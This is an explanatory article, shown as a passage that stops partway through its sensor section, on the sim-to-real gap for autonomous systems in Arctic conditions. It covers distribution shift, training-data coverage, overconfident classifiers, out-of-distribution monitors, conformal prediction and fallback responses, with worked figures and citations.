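# The sim-to-real gap for autonomous systems in the Arctic and other unfamiliar environments, and how training-data coverage limits trust

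## What the sim-to-real gap is and why the Arctic exposes it

The sim-to-real gap is the mismatch between a simulation and the physical world, and the loss of performance that can result when a machine developed in simulation is used outside it. It matters most for autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles, drones, uncrewed ships and underwater robots, which act with little or no human control. Developers train and test these systems largely in simulation or on data from temperate, well-mapped places. Much of this training and testing does not include Arctic snow, ice, cold or darkness.

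*One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem on a small scale. It compares summer and winter recordings from a half-tonne robot that a Université Laval team drove along a forest road in Quebec. In August the camera software found usable detail throughout the image. In January the snow ahead was flat and almost blank, and the remaining detail was in the upper half of the image, among the trees. Tall snowbanks formed a kind of tunnel, where a laser scanner could measure the distance to the walls but found little that could show how far forward the robot had moved. The team had kept the published settings of its positioning software wherever it could, and developers usually evaluate such software in towns or in places with little winter.

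That comparison didn't use a simulator. A machine trained on a simulated copy of the August road would have encountered the same snow and also been affected by the simulator's errors.

### Why developers simulate, and what a simulator contains

Training on real robots is slow. Each trial ties up expensive hardware and often a person to watch and reset it, no two trials are quite alike, and an early mistake can wreck the robot or hurt a bystander. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. Such training played a key part in producing drones that beat human champions at racing. Simulation is even more attractive for the Arctic, because developers can simulate a blizzard at any time of year.

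A simulator uses two approximate models. The motion model predicts the next state of the machine and its surroundings from their current state and a command. The sensing model predicts what a camera, laser scanner or satellite receiver would output in a given state. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, reduce contact with the ground to a few points, and draw sensor noise from a bell curve of fixed width, although real noise varies with temperature, lighting and surface. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage depends on temperature and age, and they often leave out the effect of heat and cold on motors and sensors, omissions that cause little error in a laboratory at 20 °C.

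### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sim-to-real gap". The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. A policy is the learned rule that turns what a system senses into what it does, and the performance gap is the difference between how well the same policy performs in simulation and in reality.

The reality gap has a part for motion, the dynamics gap, and a part for sensing, the perception gap:

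$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

The state $s$ describes where the machine is, how fast it is moving, and what surrounds it. The action $a$ is a command such as a steering angle. $T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the probability distribution of next states that the simulator predicts after that action, and $T_{\text{real}}$ is the actual distribution. $O_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ are the corresponding distributions of sensor readings in state $s$. $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states and actions that occur in the real environment.

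A reality gap depends on both the simulator and the real environment, so the same simulator can have a small gap on the August road and a large one in January. The average gap can also be small even when the simulator is badly wrong about a rare state, such as a wheel on bare ice.

For the performance gap, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward it collects on average over a run:

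$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

$R$ is the reward for one step, which the developers define to express the task numerically. The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. $t$ is the step number, and $H$ is the last step. The policy picks each action $a_t$ using a running estimate of the state, based on past readings and actions. As a simplified example, suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for a finished run and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If it finishes 95 of 100 runs in simulation and 60 of 100 outdoors, its performance gap is 0.35.

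Sim-to-real transfer requires a high return in reality as well as a small performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues write its aim as making the performance gap as small as possible. A robot that never leaves the depot would meet that aim, taken literally, because its return is zero in both simulation and reality.

### Why the two gaps need not match

A small reality gap can produce a large performance gap because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits simulator errors. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2020 report by Kadian and colleagues of policies that took shortcuts through space a real robot could not cross. A simulator with that fault might be accurate everywhere else. Its measured reality gap could be tiny, because the gap is averaged over states that real robots reach, and they cannot reach the inside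 of a wall. Yet a policy that depends on the shortcut fails on its first real attempt. Small errors can also add up over a long run. A constant heading error of one degree puts a vehicle about 17 metres off course after a kilometre.

The simulator's scoring can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot inserts a part and succeeds once the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture.

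A perception gap can also be harmless. A simulator that draws snow in the wrong shade of white has a perception gap at every step, but a policy that steers by the shapes of tree trunks works just as well. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore consider a perfect copy of reality unattainable, and also unnecessary if the policy tolerates the differences. The same navigation paper cites a finding by Truong and colleagues (2022) that lower-fidelity simulation can improve real-world navigation, which suggests that more detail does not always help.

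*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes three terms that are easily confused. Fidelity is how accurately a model represents selected properties of its reference system. Realism is a broader resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. Robustness is stability under disturbance. A policy can be robust to every disturbance in a simulator even if that simulator corresponds poorly to the world.

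Developers need simulated scores to predict real ones. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms and similar machines, reports a linear correlation of 0.84 between the two for a model trained only on real data. That is a good result for comparing scores, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of the performance gap. Simulated scores that were all 30 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the real ones.

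### Distribution shift, coverage and the operational design domain

Even an accurate simulator is little help if it simulates the wrong conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on, in simulation or in the field, and those it meets in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define its main kinds for a system that assigns a label $y$ to an input $x$, such as "road" to a patch of an image.

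- In covariate shift the inputs change, while the right label for any given input stays the same. In symbols, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. A vision system trained by day and used at night meets this.
- In label shift the mix of labels $p(y)$ changes, while each kind of thing looks as it did before. On a northern track there may be more snowmobiles and fewer bicycles.
- In concept shift the inputs look the same and the right label changes. A smooth white surface that meant firm ground in the training data may be thin ice over water.

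Researchers often assume covariate shift or label shift alone because both are intuitive and easy to compute with. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither assumption is sufficient for common tasks, and studies a form of shift that combines them. When an Arctic winter begins, all three kinds of shift plausibly occur at once.

Hodge and colleagues use a simpler division for a policy that acts, between shifts that change only its observations and shifts that change how the world responds to its actions, such as a different tyre friction. Snow changes both what a vehicle observes and how well its tyres grip, so the vehicle may misjudge its position just when its commands have less effect than usual.

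Training-data coverage is the range of conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the training data contain in useful numbers. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and splits coverage into completeness and representativeness. Completeness is whether the data contain the relevant combinations of conditions, and representativeness is whether conditions appear in the proportions expected in use.

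Coverage runs out fastest for combinations of conditions. Temperature, light, snow cover, visibility and satellite reception, at four levels each, give 1,024 combinations. In its guidance, the agency anticipates a check of pairs of conditions, of which there are 160. A data set could contain every pair and still have no example of deep snow at night, at −35 °C, without a satellite fix.

Stefani and colleagues measure representativeness one condition at a time. They compare the condition's expected shares $P$ with its shares in the data $Q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_x P(x)\log\left(P(x)/Q(x)\right)$, which is zero when the two agree. Suppose a vehicle will spend 30% of its working hours in darkness, but only 3% of its training data are dark. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.46, which falls in the band they label "poor". Their bands are rules of thumb with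 no regulatory force. A data set can pass the separate checks for darkness and snow without containing a single snowy night, so they also check combinations of conditions.

The comparison also requires knowing the expected shares. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can only infer these from limited data, and so express representativeness as an interval rather than a single figure. Records are thin in much of the Arctic, so an interval that reflects this uncertainty would be wide there.

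The operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, now has regulatory weight. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). However, the domain describes what the manufacturer intends, so it can include snow even if the manufacturer has little data from snow.

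### What is unusual about the Arctic

Arctic conditions strain an autonomous system's hardware, sensors and communications with its operators at the same time. The Canadian defence department warns that a drone that works elsewhere may not work in the Arctic. Defence Stories' *Operating drones in the Arctic* (2026) cites cold often below −30 °C, icing, strong wind, snow, weaker satellite coverage and degraded GPS. The department's researchers therefore test autonomous systems in the region, during exercises such as Operation NANOOK. They examine how the systems navigate without GPS, drive in convoy, perform in the cold and operate when communications are disrupted.

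*High Stakes in the High North*, a report by Borsari and Davis for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, also lists long polar nights, fog, and uniform snow and ice, which make navigation by camera difficult. On land, vehicles must cross deep snow and permafrost. At sea, most commercial uncrewed vessels tolerate waves of no more than about four metres. Under the ice, robots must rely on inertial and acoustic navigation, which loses accuracy with distance. Snow also changes the shape of the terrain. In trials in a Quebec forest, *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021) found that accumulated snow severely disrupted positioning that matched laser scans to a stored map.

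Weak communications also mean that Arctic systems need more autonomy in the conditions that training data cover least. In a city, a vehicle that cannot interpret its surroundings may be able to stop and call a remote operator. In the Arctic, satellite links are scarce, especially above 75° north, and TechSpot, a technology news site, notes that geomagnetic storms degrade digital communications. Borsari and Davis conclude that Arctic drones must compute on board and react without constant operator input.

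Those data are thin because few people live there and visits are expensive. TechSpot puts the population density of Arctic Scandinavia and Finland at about two people per square kilometre and argues that this leaves AI with almost nothing to analyse. The article is referring to military data feeds, but a sparse population also means few roads and few passing cameras. Even in more accessible subarctic forest, Boxan and colleagues needed 35 field days to collect 64 kilometres of recordings. Politics limits the data further. Russia holds more than half of the Arctic coastline, and *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Conway, 2026) describes reduced access to Russian environmental data since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

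Borsari and Davis found that most NATO members give priority to systems designed for temperate climates and adapt them for the Arctic only later, which The Washington Times (2026) describes as adding heating elements or insulation. Only the largest drones have enough power for aircraft-style anti-icing, according to Radio Canada International's *NATO scrambles for drones that can survive the Arctic*. This evidence concerns military purchasing, and civilian makers may do better. Some suitable hardware does exist, such as the quadcopters certified for cold weather that Norway has bought. But a heater only protects the battery and doesn't change the data the system was trained on.

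### Simulator error and missing conditions

A vehicle may slide past a junction on packed snow because its developers simulated the snow with too much friction. This is a simulator error about a known condition, and the developers can find it. *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. If the real vehicle takes 40 metres to stop and the simulated one takes 25, the developers know which part of the simulator to correct and can check the correction on the same stretch of snow.

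Suppose the vehicle slid on refrozen meltwater hidden under fresh snow, a condition nobody had simulated or recorded in the field. The developers would have no pair of simulated and real runs to compare. Their estimate of the dynamics gap may still have been excellent, because it averaged only over the states they had recorded. A better match to dry gravel, or even to packed snow, would not have revealed the missing condition.

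Hodge and colleagues make a related distinction using a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but too few training images show it. A third sign may appear in the data often enough and still be misread because the detector was trained badly. The detector fails in the same way each time, but the first case calls for restricting where the car may drive, the second for more data, and the third for better training. Adding snow to the stated domain moves an Arctic road from the first case to the second, because the car may then legally drive there but has no more training data than before.

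## What happens when conditions lie outside the training data

A trained model gives an output for any input in the right format. A road detector trained only on pictures of dry asphalt will still label every patch of a snowfield and give each label a confidence score. These labels are more likely to be wrong than labels on dry asphalt, but the confidence scores may be just as high.

### Why the error rises

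Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, often millions of them, until its average error on the training examples is small. Many settings of the parameters fit the examples about equally well. They produce similar predictions for inputs close to the examples but can differ widely on other inputs. If the examples include no snow, training settles on one of these settings without checking how it handles snow. For example, the model may have learned that a road is darker than its verges, which is true of asphalt in summer but not of a snow-covered track.

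Developers often assume that training, test and operating data come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues argue that training data are rarely representative in military operations. They describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, walking in single file and hiding under cardboard boxes. The training data contained nobody moving like that, so the system did not classify the Marines as people.

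A test score hides the problem if the test set has the same gaps as the training set. Suppose 99% of the test images are temperate and the model gets 1% of them wrong, while 1% are Arctic and it gets 40% of those wrong. The average error is

$$0.99\times 1\% + 0.01\times 40\% = 0.99\% + 0.40\% = 1.39\%$$

A vehicle working in Svalbard would have a 40% error. If the developers deleted the Arctic images from the test set, the reported error would fall to 1%, but the vehicle would be no safer.

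Training minimises the same average error. A second model might have 2% error on temperate images and 15% on Arctic ones. Its average error would be 2.13%, higher than the first model's, so ordinary training would select the first. Developers can change this by counting each Arctic image 99 times, which gives the two climates equal weight. The averages then become 20.5% for the first model and 8.5% for the second, and training selects the second.

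Reweighting makes the average noisier. If 100 Arctic images in a set of 10,000 each get 99 times the weight of the others, they carry half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 396, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as one from 396 equally weighted images. If all 100 came from one road on one afternoon, extra weight would not add a second road or a snowstorm. With no Arctic images at all, reweighting does nothing because there are no images to give the extra weight to. In covariate shift, the correct weight for an image $x$ is $p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, how much more often it occurs in use than in training, and that ratio is undefined where $p_{\text{train}}(x)=0$.

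In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving data set. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on images of real fog, rain, snow and night from another data set, ACDC. The detectors' accuracy score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell by 16–24% in snow and by 50–63% at night, but by at most 3% in fog. In snow, the score for cars hardly changed, while the score for buses fell by 45–66%, although the snow images contained only 68 buses. The two data sets also come from different roads and cameras, so weather may not account for the whole loss.

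### A bound on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error. Their source domain is where the labelled training data come from, such as temperate roads, and their target domain is where the system will work. For any yes-or-no classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers,

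$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error in the target domain, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error in the source domain, which developers can measure.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between the inputs of the two domains. Take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. Estimating it takes images from both domains but no labels.
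- $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint model, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

The proof starts from the fact that the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of the best joint model plus the rate at which $h$ disagrees with that model in the target. The divergence term limits how far this rate can exceed their disagreement rate in the source, and that source rate is at most the sum of the two models' source errors.

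The last term, $\lambda$, covers concept shift. Suppose the images are the same in both domains, but for 20% of them the right answer changes from "firm ground" to "thin ice". The divergence is then zero, but every classifier's errors on the two domains must add up to at least 20%, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.20. Detecting this shift requires labelled images from the target domain.

The bound is far too loose to certify a vehicle. A class of networks that can easily tell snowy images from dry ones has a divergence close to its maximum of 2, so half of it adds nearly 1 to the limit. An error of at most 101% is true of every classifier. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term:

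$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is, $m'$ is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $d=1{,}000$, which is tiny for a neural network, a million images from each domain and $\delta=0.05$, this term alone is 0.68. Developers also cannot calculate $\lambda$ without the labelled Arctic data they lack. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is relative to a benchmark classifier, because they assume no particular relationship between the domains. The bound also applies to independent decisions, whereas a vehicle's steering affects its next image.

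The analysis is more useful for deciding how to use a few labelled Arctic images. Developers can minimise $\alpha\varepsilon_T+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_S$, a weighted average of the error on the Arctic data ($\varepsilon_T$) and the error on the source data ($\varepsilon_S$). As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the difference between the domains matters less, but the result depends more on the small Arctic sample. The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the divergence between the domains, the amount of data from each and the complexity of the hypothesis class.

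### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier usually derives its confidence from the softmax function, which turns one score per class into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages only compare the available classes. If the classes are "road", "verge" and "vehicle", the classifier has to label thin ice as one of them, and a confidence of 99% means that one score was much higher than the other two.

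Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs become more extreme. ReLU networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is a linear function, plus a constant, within each. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. At some point $\alpha x$ enters a region that it never leaves, where the score for class $k$ is

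$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gap between the top two scores then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax turns that gap into near certainty. If two classes have a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=2$, 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$. The result holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of reducing overconfidence, only delays the rise. Rejecting low-confidence outputs doesn't help either, since these outputs have high confidence.

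The theorem doesn't establish how confident a camera system will be about a snowfield, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot move infinitely far from the training data. Overconfidence is also not inevitable. Hein and colleagues show that networks whose scores fade with distance from the training examples give all classes nearly equal confidence far away. They also reduced the confidence of ordinary networks by training them to give low-confidence predictions on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data.

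Experimental results are mixed. Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error, the average difference between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. In snow, it rose from 0.20 to 0.24 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.54 for DETR, but it stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for three detectors from the YOLO family. One of these, YOLOv8m, had a slightly lower calibration error at night than in clear daylight, yet the share of people it found fell from 54% to 32%. The calibration error did not reflect the missed people because it is calculated only from detections.

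Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, warn that a badly degraded image may produce few or no detections, with high confidence that nothing is there. An empty list of detections can therefore mean that the road is empty or that snow is covering the lens. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports that a mobile robot's model was confident in every prediction, although the paper's detection method classed about half of them as out-of-distribution.

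### How a running system detects unfamiliar input

Developers can add a monitor that scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most camera monitors use features, the numbers a network computes from an image, because raw pixels change with every small movement.

Some monitors measure distance. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image's features to the closest training examples. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features $z$ with the training average $\mu$, while allowing for the normal spread of the data $\Sigma$:

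$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

A change in a feature that hardly varied during training adds more to this distance than an equal change in one that varied a lot. Density monitors estimate how common an input's combination of features was in training and raise an alarm if it was rare.

Developers can also train several models from different random starting points, called an ensemble, and compare their answers. Five models might estimate that a snowbank is 11.8 to 12.3 metres away on a familiar road, but anywhere from 6 to 31 metres away in a whiteout. Such disagreement is a useful sign that the estimates are unreliable. However, the models usually share their training data and therefore its gaps, so all five may mistake a snow-covered lake for a field. An ensemble's intervals can be too narrow even on familiar images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and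 Dhakal, 2026) lists a 2024 test by Timans and colleagues on everyday photographs, in which an ensemble's intervals contained the true position of an object 21% of the time, against a target of 90%.

### How well the monitors work in bad weather

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it fails to flag. A stricter threshold flags more inputs, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

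*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses large pretrained image models to extract features from clear-weather driving images, then estimates the density of those features to build input monitors. The monitors were tested on real bad-weather images from ACDC. Becker and colleagues trained a small extra network to sort images by the type and strength of their degradation, and scored each image by its distance from a clean average. They compared this method with older ones on photographs with artificial corruptions, including blur, noise and simulated snow.

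| Monitor | Test images | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density (Keser and colleagues) | Real fog | 5% | 8% |
| | Real night | 5% | 2% |
| | Real rain | 5% | 35% |
| | Real snow | 5% | 4% |
| Distance from clean images (Becker and colleagues) | Mildest to heaviest corruption | 5% | 26% to 9% |
| Mahalanobis distance (same test) | Mildest to heaviest corruption | 5% | 80% to 57% |
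| Nearest neighbour (same test) | Mildest to heaviest corruption | 5% | 83% to 66% |

The 4% result for snow is encouraging, but this monitor was among the best of dozens of combinations that Keser and colleagues tried. Developers who had to choose a combination before seeing any snow could do worse. In a comparison on dense simulated fog, a nearest-neighbour monitor missed 88% of the images.

Real snow was harder for Becker and colleagues' monitor to detect. They measured how often a randomly chosen bad-weather image scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen clear one, where 50% is guessing. For heavy snow, training on simulated weather raised this figure from 69% to 72% on one data set and from 85% to 95% on another. For light snow, the same training raised it from 51% to 81%. The monitor did no better than guessing at four of the five levels of artificial darkening and detected only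 the most extreme one, which is a particular concern for operation during polar night.

Alarms also don't closely track how much accuracy is lost. ACDC fog lowered the accuracy of Mahin and colleagues' detectors by at most 3%, yet the density monitor in the table flagged 92% of fog images. Rain lowered accuracy by 19–35%, and the monitor missed a third of the rain images. This comparison is rough because the training sets differed. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found a better match in simulated fog, where light fog was hard to detect but also had little effect on performance. In another test by Keser and colleagues, a model trained on German streets labelled scenes from Indian ones. Discarding the least familiar three quarters of the images raised its score modestly, from 44 to 49 out of 100.

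A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a machine that runs all day, because at one image per second it produces 180 false alarms an hour. Developers can require several alarms in a row, but neighbouring images resemble each other, so false alarms come in runs too, and waiting for more alarms delays the detection of a real change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a detector that adds up evidence of a change over successive steps. Its false-alarm rate stayed stable, but its average delay rose from 8.2 steps with full knowledge of the new conditions to 12.4 with none. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel about 17 metres during the longer delay.

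### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the model is poor. Developers collect $n$ familiar examples that they did not use in training and calculate a score for each, with higher scores meaning a worse fit. For an error rate of $\alpha$, they use the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold. The score of a new familiar example exceeds this threshold with probability at most $\alpha$.

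The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the old and new examples could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the number of examples limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failure alarms for a robot that pushes a chair, with thresholds set at the 95th percentile of scores from only ten familiar runs. The conformal rule would set the threshold at the eleventh-smallest of those ten scores, which does not exist. Even with the threshold at the highest score, the next familiar run has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of setting off the alarm. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs.

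Taylor and colleagues applied a related method, conformal risk control, to the confidence threshold of an object detector. A lower threshold finds more objects but produces more false detections. They choose the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed in the $n$ calibration images. The $1/(n+1)$ allows for a new image in which the detector misses everything. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in the calibration images.

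Weather can make calibration and test images non-exchangeable because a snowstorm lasts for many images in a row and may be rare in the calibration set. With misses limited to 20%, a threshold set on clear-day images missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. In a smaller collection of fog, rain, snow and sand images, separate thresholds produced only 1.6 to 6.2 per image. The vehicle must also identify the current weather to choose the right threshold, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

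Weighted variants give more influence to calibration examples that resemble the current conditions. Developers can use the same ratio as in covariate shift, weighting each input by how much more common it has become, but in practice they have to estimate that ratio. In a 2024 test by Farinhas and colleagues, listed by Taylor and colleagues, weighting cut the miss rate on simulated data with sudden changes from 24.6% to 19.6%, below the limit of 20%. However, the guarantee includes a penalty for the remaining difference between the calibration data and the new conditions, and nobody knows the size of that penalty in practice. Weighting also can't compensate for calibration data that contain nothing like an Arctic winter.

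### Inputs that no monitor can separate

Some failures lie beyond any monitor, however good. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $Q$ the distribution of inputs in a new condition. For every possible monitor,

$$\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

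Fresh snow over ice can look exactly like fresh snow over gravel. The distance between their camera images is then zero, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 95% of the ice, no better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. More training images would not help, because the images don't show what is under the snow. In the terms of Aljalbout and colleagues, the observations are the same but the dynamics differ.

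A monitor that learns from familiar data alone can also miss new conditions. If it is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, it will raise no alarm for any new condition that produces inputs within the set it accepts. Developers can therefore show a low miss rate for conditions they have tested or can describe mathematically, but not for every condition that might occur. Becker and colleagues, for example, built their monitor for degraded images and do not claim that it detects unfamiliar objects.

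A vehicle can sometimes detect hidden ice by comparing its predicted motion with its actual motion. If the wheels turn at 3 metres per second and the vehicle advances at 1.5, they are slipping. This method works only after the wheels have reached the ice, and it needs a speed measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels. Motor torque also falls with battery voltage, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so a vehicle that accelerates more slowly than predicted may only have a cold battery. A monitor that doesn't measure wheel slip could misclassify this as a slippery road.

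### What a system can do after an alarm

An alarm is only useful if the machine has a safe response to it. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers plan the response before deployment, including the immediate action, an assessment of how serious the alarm is, and steps to correct the problem. Becker and colleagues suggest taking another image, processing the image differently or switching to another model. A vehicle may also be able to rely on a sensor that the conditions affect less. These responses take few resources, so they make sense even when many alarms are false.

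A ground vehicle's next choice is often to slow down. Braking distance on a given surface grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to about a quarter. The vehicle also gets more sensor readings per metre. In deep snow, though, it may need momentum to avoid getting stuck.

Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a delivery robot on a pavement, but it is less safe on a road in a whiteout, where the next driver may not see the vehicle, or on sea ice of unknown thickness. Handing over to a remote operator requires a working link and enough time for the operator to understand the situation. It may not help much if the operator sees the same blank white image.

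An underwater robot beneath the ice can't just turn off its thrusters and stop, because currents would carry it away. Many such robots are slightly buoyant so that they float to the surface after a failure, but under ice they end up pressed against its underside, out of reach of satellites and possibly of their crew. Turning back is usually better while the battery still allows it. A robot with ten hours of energy can turn back after four hours and arrive with two hours to spare. After six hours, it can't reach its starting point at the same speed and needs another opening in the ice. By then, its estimate of its position is also less accurate.

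Aircraft have a similar problem. A fixed-wing drone stalls if it slows down too much. A quadcopter can hover, but hovering uses up the battery, and ice may keep building up on the propellers. Landing immediately could put it in open water or on thin ice.

The more dangerous a fallback is, the less readily a machine should use it. Let $p$ be the probability that continuing would cause a failure, $L$ the loss from that failure and $F$ the loss from the fallback. If the fallback prevents the failure, it is the better choice when $pL>F$. For a car that can pull over safely, $F$ might be a thousandth of $L$, so a risk above 0.1% would justify stopping. For a robot under ice, aborting might cause a loss 30% as large as a failure would, so the risk would have to exceed 30%. The robot would need a much less sensitive alarm than the car, so it would miss more of the conditions that its training data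 left out.

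## How cameras, lidar, radar and sonar misread snow and ice

A sensor measures something simple, such as the brightness of a pixel or the time an echo takes to return. Software infers from this where the machine is and what surrounds it. In snow and ice, the software often draws the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) relates the causes of bad sensor data to two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but not well enough for the conditions. Weather mostly falls under ISO 21448, so a hardware self-test may find nothing wrong with a sensor whose data come mostly from snowflakes.

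Much of the field evidence concerns positioning. Odometry estimates position by adding up measured motion from a known start, so its errors accumulate. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds a map while finding the machine's position in it, and can correct some of the accumulated error when the machine returns to a mapped place.

### Cameras in snow, low sun and darkness

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel during an exposure. The brightest reading of a standard 12-bit camera is about 4,096 times its faintest, a range of 72 decibels. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) shows, with images from a Quebec forest, that sunlit snow next to shaded trees can exceed that range. Some of the snow then comes out pure white and some of the trees pure black, with no detail in those areas. The team carried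 a camera rig that cycled through six exposure times, from 1 to 32 milliseconds, and used the images to compare eight automatic-exposure methods on identical scenes. The classical method did best, ahead of newer ones designed to preserve detail for positioning software.

A low sun causes glare and lens flare, and darkness leaves cameras too little light. Cold can also disrupt exposure control. When Boxan and colleagues did fieldwork, one of their cameras produced only overexposed images on the coldest day, at about −25 °C.

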